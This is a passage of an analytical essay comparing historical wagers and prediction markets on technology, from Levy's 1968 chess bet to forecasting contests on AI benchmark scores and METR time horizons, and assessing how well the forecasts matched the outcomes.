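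### How much sooner prices moved

The search-ranking case shows that an insider with millions of dollars may still shorten the lag very little. Spagnuolo allegedly saw the data seven weeks early, but according to Dubach, the $3 million went into the trading account only on 3 December, the day before Google published the list. Waiting made sense for the trader because it tied up money for less time and gave others less chance to copy the bets. Prosecutors allege some trading from mid-October, so a few prices may have moved earlier.

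The account staked about $2.75 million and collected about $3.9 million, or roughly 70 cents staked for each dollar collected. Much of the money therefore went on outcomes that already looked likely, or that the account's own purchases had made look likely.

The suspected insider bets on AI launches came hours to weeks before the news. Even if insiders placed all of them, the bets made prices reflect the news sooner only for launch dates, a statement and a change of chief executive. A launch date is easy to bet on because dozens of employees may know it, it needs no interpretation and the contract pays soon. The Gemini 3.0 contract alone drew $6 million in trading, about 67 times the amount traded on all the Arena score contracts by mid-May 2026. An employee who knew that an unreleased model would score 1700 could have made very little from a contract with $5,000 of trading, and would have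 risked a well-paid job.

No comparable case involving a capability milestone has become public. Some people at OpenAI knew their model's Olympiad score before the announcement, yet Manifold's price stayed below 50% until then. They would have lost money buying yes on the real-money exchanges, because a private model's score didn't count there.

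## Bets and markets on earlier technologies

People were betting on machine progress long before AI companies had results to keep secret, and many of the old bets have settled. The record is small and uneven, but we can compare what the stakes implied with what happened.

### A chess player against the AI researchers

In August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh during an AI workshop, the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading AI researcher, in a friendly game. McCarthy told him that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong. Their host, Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's department of machine intelligence, took half the bet (Levy and Newborn 1982, *The Levy Bet*).

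Others joined later. Levy lists them in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006).

| Date | Who bet against Levy | Stake added | Total against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | John McCarthy | £250 | £250 |
| 1968 | Donald Michie | £250 | £500 |
| About 1969 | Seymour Papert, AI researcher | £250 | £750 |
| About 1971 | Ed Kozdrowicki, chess programmer | £250 | £1,000 |
| About 1974 | Donald Michie again | £250 | £1,250 |

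Levy mentions no odds, so he presumably matched each stake with an equal one of his own. Treated as a betting pool, the stakes implied a 50% chance that a program would beat him by the end of August 1978, and they would have implied the same however many people had joined, because Levy matched them all. An even bet shows only that one side thinks the chance is above 50% and the other thinks it is below.

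A poll of the five men would have given a higher figure than their stakes did. Four of them worked on AI and thought the program was more likely than not to succeed, and Papert was so confident that he wanted to bet on five years instead of ten. Levy taught undergraduates to program and had easily beaten a chess program a few weeks before the party. He thought McCarthy didn't realise how difficult chess was. The stakes came closer to the outcome than the headcount only because Levy was willing to bet as much as the other four combined, as Hanson hoped someone like Wegener would do.

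The size of Levy's stake is harder to interpret. He was earning £895 a year, so £500 was more than half his salary. A Kelly bettor whose total wealth was £895 would stake £500 at even odds if he put his chance of losing at 22%. But Levy says he was certain of winning, chose the figure arbitrarily and didn't expect McCarthy to accept. Michie's second stake is just as hard to interpret, because it came with a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop, so he was partly betting on his own future work.

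The deciding match took place in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, which ran on one of the most powerful computers of the day. Levy nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two with slow plans that took more moves to unfold than the program could calculate. In the fourth he tried sharp, tactical chess to see what would happen, and the program beat him. He returned to slow plans in the fifth and won the match 3½ to 1½. By the rating formula that Arena borrowed from chess, that score implies a gap of about 150 points, though Levy thought the real gap was at least 200.

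Nobody had written the bet down. McCarthy originally claimed that a program would be able to beat Levy, and one did in the fourth game. Holders of yes on a Polymarket contract would surely have disputed the result, but McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter. He wrote that he didn't mind losing because he had expected Levy's opponent to be an intelligent program, while the real progress had come from programs that searched huge numbers of positions by brute force. According to Levy, Kozdrowicki never paid. An exchange removes that risk by collecting the money in advance.

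### What Levy got right and wrong afterwards

Levy made another bet in 1979, for $1,000 over five years, with the computer scientist Dan McCracken. He won that too, by beating the reigning computer chess champion, Cray Blitz. He could see the programs getting stronger, so he then stopped betting and put up $1,000 of a $5,000 prize for the first team to defeat him. Deep Thought did so at the end of 1989, winning all four games, the score Levy had predicted.

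So the AI researchers had been too optimistic by eleven years. Levy did better, though not in his longer-range forecasts. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet were extended by ten years, to 1988, and he was right with about a year to spare. In the same passage, which PaperBackSwap reproduces, he speculated that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century and that an electronic world champion belonged in "a science fiction book". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Levy's bets covered the claims he felt safest about, so anyone judging him by the bets alone would miss this mistake.

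Experts in general did no better at predicting whether a computer would ever defeat the best human chess player. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a panel at a 1984 computing conference that could not agree on the question. About two years later, Levy plotted the ratings implied by the programs' main results against humans by year and fitted a straight line to them. The line projected a match victory over the world champion in 1997.

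Levy did not fully trust his own extrapolation. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, he doubted that IBM could close the gap in little more than a year, because he had spent so long listening to people predict progress faster than it came. The extrapolation was also a little lucky, since he believes Kasparov was still the slightly stronger player when he lost. Even so, it did better than the panel and better than Levy's later judgement. None of his bets could have given the date that the extrapolation gave, because each covered only whether a program would beat a particular player by a set deadline.

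### The Foresight Exchange

In the 1990s the Foresight Exchange put Hanson's proposal into practice with play money. Its players traded claims about science and society at prices between 0 and 1. Their trades produced the first large set of such prices that anyone could check.

In a 2001 letter to the journal *Science*, Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues grouped settled claims by their past price and compared each group's average price with the share of its claims that had come true. About one in five of the claims priced around 0.2 came true, according to *The power of play* (2001), NEC Research Institute's press release for the study. Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts, Closing Up Nine Points* reports an equally good match for claims priced at 80 cents.

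This result was encouraging for a game with no prizes, and it agrees with the later finding that play-money markets predicted American football as well as real-money markets did. However, it is little evidence of how well traders forecast AI, because the comparison pools scientific and societal questions of every kind. Traders who were too optimistic about AI and too pessimistic about medicine could still look well calibrated overall.

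The study also had to leave out the long-range claims because they had not settled by 2001. The press release quotes three prices from that time, and all three deadlines have passed.

| Claim | Price in 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed discovery of the Higgs boson by 2005 | 77% | No; discovery came in 2012 |
| A cure for HIV by 2005 | 14% | No |
| A base on the Moon by 2025 | 50% | No |

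The average Brier score for these three is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. This is weak evidence against the traders, because even if all three prices were accurate and the claims were independent, there was about a 10% chance that none would come true. A press officer also chose the examples, so they may not be representative. Still, the misses are a reason not to assume that the good result for settled claims also holds for distant ones.

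Distant claims are harder to price accurately because betting against a wrong price can tie up a player's money for years. In *Physicists who fancy a flutter*, an article from about 2006, Griffiths found a claim on cold fusion by 2015 trading at 0.15. Most physicists would have thought that far too high. A player who bet against it would have tied up 85 cents for nine years to gain 15, a return of 1.8% a year. Even with play money, players could have put the balance to better use on claims that would settle the same month.

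### Five breakthroughs by 2010

The 2004 odds came from a bookmaker, Ladbrokes, so they are harder to interpret than a market price. At odds of 500-1, a winning £1 bet earns £500 and returns the stake, so the bettor breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. The opening odds below come from Physics World's *Taking a chance on physics*, and the later ones come from *Probability of discovery*, a blog post that a physicist wrote shortly before betting closed on 6 September.

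| Claim, by 2010 | Opening odds | Later odds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life on Saturn's moon Titan | 10,000-1 (0.01%) | Not listed | Nobody has found any |
| Detection of gravitational waves | 500-1 (0.2%) | 2-1 (33%) | First detection in 2015 |
| A fusion power station | 100-1 (1%) | 40-1 (2.4%) | Nobody has built one |
| Discovery of the Higgs boson | 6-1 (14%) | 3-1 (25%) | Discovery in 2012 |
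| The origin of cosmic rays | 4-1 (20%) | 2-1 (33%) | A claimed answer in 2007 did not hold up |

Accounts differ on where the gravitational-wave odds ended. Cardiff University's *Gravity Wave News relevant to Gravity's Shadow* gives 3-1, and Griffiths gives 10-1.

Warren Lush, who handled special bets at Ladbrokes, said he had asked experts and then set these odds "the way a bookmaker does". They were the odds at which the firm would take bets, "not the true odds". Bookmakers build in a margin, and the method that worked for the pool can't remove it here because it needs odds on both failure and success, and Ladbrokes quoted odds only on success.

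The inability to bet against a discovery matters more than the bookmaker's margin. Physicists who thought gravitational waves had no chance of being detected by 2010 could not bet on that view, so each new bet could only shorten the odds. According to CORDIS's *Bookmakers cut odds on scientific breakthroughs*, Lush said that 80% of the physicists he asked gave the detection no chance by the deadline. Even if all the others had been certain of it, the average estimate would have been 20%, while the later odds implied 33%. Lush's survey was informal, but it suggests that the fall from 500-1 reflected the opinions of an enthusiastic minority who could each stake up to £25.

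The enthusiasts understood the physics but misjudged the timetable. In *Gambling on Gravitational Waves* (2004), a physicist on the GEO detector said that if the waves didn't turn up in the next few years, scientists were certain to find them around 2010, after an upgrade to the American detectors. Amos reported in *Still waiting to bag the big one* (August 2009) that the teams had found nothing and were still upgrading. The bet on the Higgs boson also depended on a timetable, since the collider meant to find it had yet to be switched on.

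If the later odds were accurate and the claims independent, there was about a 49% chance that none of the four claims not about cosmic rays would come true by 2010. That result is widely remembered as a defeat for the physicists, but it would happen about half the time even if their odds were accurate. Four claims are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one unless the forecasts are extreme.

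The cosmic-ray claim shows a different problem, which is that a bookmaker could reasonably have paid out on a result that later weakened. In November 2007 an observatory in Argentina traced 27 of the most energetic rays to black holes in nearby galaxies, and Physics World reported this as *Cosmic-ray mystery solved at last*. The correlation later proved "not very significant", according to Astronomy Now's *Highest-energy cosmic rays have extragalactic origin* (2017). The evidence that high-energy rays come from outside the galaxy arrived ten years after the Physics World headline.

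Forecasters tried again to predict the discovery of gravitational waves after the detectors were upgraded. On 18 January 2016, Metaculus opened the question *Will the advanced LIGO team announce the discovery of gravitational waves* (2016), with a deadline at the end of March. Its 70 forecasters gave a 75% chance. The team announced the discovery on 11 February, having known about the signal for almost five months. The high probability for such a short deadline suggests that news of the signal had already leaked. Metaculus resolved the question on 31 March, a settlement lag of seven weeks.

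### Two names and a sum of money

Most public bets on technology are simpler than these, with one named person on each side. In 2001 Kevin Kelly, whom Griffiths calls the founder of *Wired* magazine, set up the Long Bets Foundation to encourage wagers lasting more than two years. In its best-known bet on AI, made in 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wagered that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, wagered that none would. Each put up $10,000, and the winner's chosen charity gets the money.

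The terms of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet are stricter than most people's idea of a Turing test. Three judges each question the machine for two hours and each of three people for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median score for humanness must be at least as high as those of two of the three people. Kurzweil can win as soon as a machine passes, provided somebody organises the test, but Kapor has to wait for the deadline.

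The stakes of the bet were fixed in 2002, so unlike an exchange price, which may be slow to reflect news, they cannot reflect any later news. The even stakes imply that Kurzweil put the probability above 50% and Kapor put it below, and they would be the same in 2026 even if both men had changed their minds.

Physicists have settled more of their bets, and their wagers show how flexible private bets can be. In 2000 participants at a meeting in Copenhagen signed a wager on whether the Large Hadron Collider would find evidence of supersymmetry, a theory that predicts a partner for every known particle, by 2010. By 2011 the collider was so late that the winning side agreed to wait five more years. Everyone could also switch sides, but few did, according to NBIA (2016), a Copenhagen physics institute that hosted a workshop for most of the participants that year. The sceptics won in 2016. Frank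 Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, also extended a $1,000 bet on supersymmetry by a year before conceding to Garrett Lisi, according to Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016).

Extending the deadline was fair to people who wanted to know whether the theory was right, but it hides a mistake from anyone studying forecasts of timing. The people who signed yes were wrong about the date in the original claim, whatever the collider eventually found.

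Losing money doesn't necessarily change a belief either. Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016) reports that David Gross, another Nobel laureate, lost a separate bet on supersymmetry and said he would continue to believe in it. A bet also doesn't always show what someone wants or expects. The physicist Tommaso Dorigo bet $1,000 that the collider would find no new physics by the end of 2010. He expected to win but told Griffiths he would be much happier if he lost, so the bet was partly insurance against disappointment. An AI researcher who dreads rapid progress might bet on it for the same reason, and accept worse odds than she believes are fair.

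### The bets people remember

Almost every milestone in these stories missed its deadline, so the people who bet on technology in this small collection were too optimistic. That may not be true of technology forecasts in general, because a public bet usually starts when someone makes a bold claim and someone else objects. Nobody at the party in Edinburgh would have bet half a year's salary on whether computers would get slightly better at chess, so the record contains few ordinary forecasts that came true on time.

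Fame also affects which bets people remember. Stephen Hawking is remembered for losing $100 to Gordon Kane when physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, as International Business Times' *Cosmic Inflation Inflates Hawking's Ego in 'Bragging Rights' Bet* recounts. Griffiths records that Hawking had earlier won a bet with Kane that a previous collider would not find it. Someone who counted only the famous loss would think Hawking had been wrong about the particle from the start.

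Refused bets leave even less evidence of what people believed. The physicist Jorge Hirsch believed he had found a flaw in the standard theory of superconductivity, and asked 500 colleagues who disagreed to bet $100 each that an experiment would prove him wrong. When Griffiths wrote, Hirsch had raised $340 of the $50,000. His colleagues may have doubted that the experiment would ever happen, or thought the bet was beneath them, so their refusal is almost no evidence of how likely they thought he was to be right.

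In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his midterm exams. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would earn A grades on at least five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, and Caplan gave it an A on a new midterm. One A was not enough to win Barnett the bet, but it came almost six years before the deadline. Like Levy's opponents, Caplan was an expert in the subject of his bet, but he underestimated the pace of progress, while they had overestimated it.

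## What forecasts of AI milestones said and what happened

Caplan's bet reflected one economist's judgement, but since 2016 several groups have asked hundreds of people to forecast AI milestones and compared their answers with the results. Forecasters usually underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. They did not underestimate everything about AI, though, and some got better with practice.

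### Go in 2016

In January 2016, Google's DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, a professional Go player. On Metaculus, where nobody stakes money, the forecast that a program would beat a professional rose from 30% before the news to 90% after it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). It stayed below 100% because people disagreed about whether the match was official enough to count.

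The 30% forecast looks too low, but DeepMind announced the match months after it took place, so at least part of the surprise came from that delay. The question also covered only 2016, so someone could have expected the milestone within a few years and still have thought 30% was about right for that year.

In March, AlphaGo next played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In a January poll on a Go players' forum, reproduced in the thread *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, 71% expected Lee to win. The 571 unpaid forecasters who answered Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) ended up giving AlphaGo a 98% chance. But the question closed on 12 March, after AlphaGo had won the first two of five games, so the final forecast is little evidence of foresight.

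After those two games, 73 people answered the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and gave him a 25% chance, or about 9% per game if the games were independent. Lee won one of them. The forecasters may have been slightly too confident in AlphaGo, though a single result is little evidence of that.

### The paid contest on four benchmarks

One of the largest forecasting errors came from a contest that paid people for accuracy. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, opened it on Hypermind in August 2021. Participants forecast the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years.

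| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise simple actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Name the object in a small picture altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

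The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to rise by 5.8 points, but it rose by 43.4. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tail of the range forecasters had thought possible.

The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day that settled the forecast. The previous best was about 7%. If the contest had ended a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high, and people might now cite the contest as an example of too much optimism.

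Hypermind's website limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter. This may explain part of the MMLU miss, but one participant thought that even without the limit, 50.3% on MATH would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety used software without the limit and gave about a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

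In the second year, the best MATH score rose to 69.6%. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts this time, and the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's range included the MATH result, but GPT-4's MMLU score was far above anything Hypermind's forecasters had considered likely. Sarma and colleagues likewise describe Metaculus and Steinhardt as best calibrated and Hypermind's forecasts as furthest below the results.

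Steinhardt warned in July 2022 that the median MMLU forecast on Hypermind was only 72.5%, although he estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. The forecasters had another month to respond. One participant who could have helped skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

Surveyed experts do not seem to have done better. In mid-2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to write a high-school history essay, or answer easily Googleable questions better than an expert. They expected both to take years, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), but ChatGPT came out within months. Whether its essays met the survey's definition is a matter of opinion, so this is weaker evidence than a benchmark score.

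### Benchmarks against other measures

A Metaculus tournament with cash prizes suggests that forecasts of AI progress were not uniformly too low, as they would have been if forecasters were simply too cautious. The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions could be scored by June 2023.

The analysis found where each result fell within the range forecasters had given. If their forecasts were unbiased, half the results should have been above the median, a tenth in the top tenth, and so on. The 69 results as a whole fitted that pattern, but they differed by subject. Benchmark scores tended to be higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers tended to be lower. Economic measures were also slightly lower, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

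The same crowd, competing for the same prizes, thus made opposite errors on different subjects. But some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. One was about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Another was about the number of new papers over six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the field's growth.

The forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. Their average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus, on a logarithmic scale where treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. About 30% of the forecasts scored zero or lower. Scores were no better on questions with more forecasters or a shorter wait for the answer.

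Metaculus reviewed its own record on all AI questions up to early 2023 and reached a more favorable conclusion. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Giving more weight to forecasters with good records improved it to 0.182. Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions could have gone either way. But the set included questions about laws, funding and company strategy, so the overall score could be decent even if the forecasts about capability were poor.

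### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. Some were subject specialists and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They stated probabilities and tried to persuade each other, but did not trade. In 2025 the organisers scored the first 38 of 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

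| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, since better language models helped with all of them. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. However closely the outcomes were linked, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. So the superforecasters almost certainly underestimated AI, and the experts probably did. The experts' figure for the Olympiad was very close to the 8% that Christiano published the same year.

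The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about some other technologies. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual total was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, although the experts did better on AI benchmarks.

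### The forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of surprising results. AI Digest then ran an open survey on what would happen in 2025, with a public leaderboard but no trading, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The last column below divides the expected gain by the actual gain.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Share of the gain foreseen |
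|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |

This is far better than the 13% on MATH in 2022. The close match on FrontierMath was partly luck, though, because the overall median fell between two errors in opposite directions. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was roughly 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and roughly 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

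The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so OSWorld scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

Respondents also gave ranges meant to contain the right answer 80% of the time. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% of those for Cybench, and 58% of those for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast for that revenue was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that even with the right one, respondents' growth rates would have led to at most $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

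The 2025 survey resembles the Metaculus tournament on benchmarks and public opinion, but not on revenue. Respondents underestimated AI revenue, a real-world effect, by a factor of nearly two, although half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

### The forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The apparent five-year error is based on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in the comments. GPT-5.2 had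 solved five of them. Earlier models had together solved three, but none had solved more than one.

The panel's next test used the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

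When the panel began answering on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and less than 20 minutes below the experts', with almost eight months of the year left.

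In April, play-money traders on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* similarly gave an 86% chance that the 80% horizon would reach three hours during 2026, and METR's May figure met that condition. A commenter there worried that METR might stop reporting horizons because its tasks were becoming too easy for models. Some of the remaining 14% may therefore have reflected doubt about the measurement rather than about AI progress.

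A longer-dated market, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, did worse. It covered the 50% horizon of models released by the end of that month. In September 2025 traders put a 30% chance on 16 hours or more, which would have required the horizon to double about every 4.6 months. By December they had lowered the chance to 15%. METR later estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. If that model counts as released by the deadline, the traders' revision made their forecast less accurate.

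In February 2026, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, which ran until December, gave a 71% chance that the best time horizon would exceed 16 hours and a 34% chance that it would exceed 24. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so it may never be possible to score the upper part of that forecast properly.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made ten other forecasts in January 2026. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) counted two as clearly achieved: playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad. AI systems had probably also made a simple visual novel and had arguably done the mathematics for a top journal paper, but none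 had organised a wedding.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her tally doesn't establish that. Her probabilities implied five successes over the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrived evenly, and she counted between two and four. She also relied heavily on two AI models for the scoring. The clearest evidence that she was too cautious is in mathematics, where she says AI was well ahead of her forecasts, while video and the organising tasks were roughly on schedule.

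### A date that moved the wrong way

The best-known forecast of general AI comes from Metaculus. In February 2021 its forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in 2036, according to Astral Codex Ten. By August 2025 their median had moved earlier, to April 2027. In July 2026 it was later again, at August 2028, even though measured capability had risen in the meantime.

Most of that 16-month delay may come from the passing of time. If forecasters in August 2025 saw the same chance of success in every future month, a median 20 months away meant a chance of about 3.4% a month. If no system had succeeded eleven months later and they had learned nothing else, the median would still be 20 months away, so it would have moved from April 2027 to March 2028. That accounts for 11 of the 16 months.

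Waiting has a larger effect if the forecast includes a long tail of late dates, as it did in 2021, when forecasters saw a 10% chance that the milestone was more than a century away. Take a forecast in which the chance of no success within t months is

20 / (20 + t)

This distribution also has a median of 20 months, but after eleven months without success, the median moves to month 42, or February 2029. Metaculus actually showed August 2028, six months earlier, so on this assumption forecasters must have received some good news about AI.

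The question's criteria probably matter too. Higher scores on software tasks do not make a laboratory more likely to attempt the Turing test or the 1984 video game that the question requires, and some forecasters may have moved their dates later because they no longer expected anyone to try.

A general loss of confidence in AI is a weaker explanation. Confidence did fall for a while in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported less confidence in very early dates, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress its author had thought plausible. But in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that one model after another had exceeded the same author's expectations. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved one forecaster's median date for a fully automated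 programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, after adding new METR results. Forecasters who tied their dates to measured capability were moving them earlier in the months before Metaculus showed August 2028.

### Why the forecasts were too low

One explanation for the errors is that people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for them. Steinhardt thought most people would score below 50% on MATH, and at least one person told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond any AI. If this explanation is right, forecasts should be too low for tasks people find hard and too high for tasks they find easy.

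| Task | For most people | Kind of forecast | Result compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | Hard | Paid contest | Far higher |
| Altered pictures, 2022 | Easy | Paid contest | Somewhat lower |
| Actions in videos, 2022 | Easy | Paid contest | Somewhat higher |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Very hard | Research tournament | Sooner |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | Very hard | Open survey | Almost the same |
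| Cybench, 2025 | Very hard | Open survey | Higher |
| OSWorld, 2025 | Easy | Open survey | Higher |

Four of the seven fit the idea. The written reasons for the Cybench forecasts also support it, since some people said the benchmark would be hard and did not look at how fast scores had been rising. Others expected laboratories to keep high scores quiet because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. But this explanation does not account for OSWorld, where tasks include adding page numbers to a document.

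Sudden jumps explain the size of the misses better than their direction. If a score has a 20% chance of leaping to 50% within a year and will otherwise be 10%, the correct median forecast is 10%, which will be far too low one year in five. A forecaster who gives that median is not mistaken, provided she also gives the leap a 20% chance. Hypermind's forecasters gave a leap almost no chance. They had some reason to give it more, because the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

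Some forecasters are also slow to learn of sudden advances. In the first round of the persuasion tournament, around July 2022, superforecasters gave 55% as their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024. Minerva had just reached 50%, but many of them apparently hadn't heard. They raised their forecasts in the second round. A news alert would have prevented that part of the error, which came from their delay in reacting to the result.

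Some forecasters learned from 2022. Metaculus and Steinhardt were well calibrated within a year, and volunteers in the 2025 survey predicted most of the gains on its benchmarks. But those volunteers were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, not the people who had been wrong in 2021. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers improved by the contest's second year, while superforecasters' estimates remained too low. In 2026, the institute's panel still gave forecasts that were too low for programming and possibly for time horizons. Improvement therefore seems to depend on who is forecasting, and a crowd can appear to have learned because its members changed from one contest to the next.

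The choice of questions is the hardest explanation to rule out. A benchmark needs tasks that are easy to specify and mark, and laboratories can train their models on such tasks. Cotra says that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that this favours AI. If the questions had covered only tasks that are harder to specify, such as planning weddings and birthday parties, the forecasts might have looked too optimistic.

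Older questions show the same thing. SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019) asked Metaculus forecasters, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* No AI had beaten a top-10 player of the strategy video game by the deadline in November 2023, and the crowd's final forecast was also for a date after the deadline. But easy marking can't be the whole explanation, because programs can mark the altered-picture test as easily as any other, and scores on it rose more slowly than expected.

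### People against a trend line

In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on 38 questions with that of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. Taking the median of their answers improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

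The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have been a very poor forecast. Extending the trend would not have predicted the 2022 surprise either, because a trend line needs several points and only a couple of models had been tested on MATH by 2021, all with low scores. Trend lines miss sudden jumps for the same reason people do.

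By 2025 there was enough data for a proper test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extrapolated scores in two steps. First they fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena by release date:

rating = c × date + d

Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score, so that the forecast can't exceed 100%:

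score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × rating + b)))

The researchers first tested the method on older data by hiding the later models and predicting their scores on six benchmarks. For the best models, the typical error was about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to the date. In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026, two of which overlap with the AI Digest survey.

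| Benchmark | Trend line | Survey median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |

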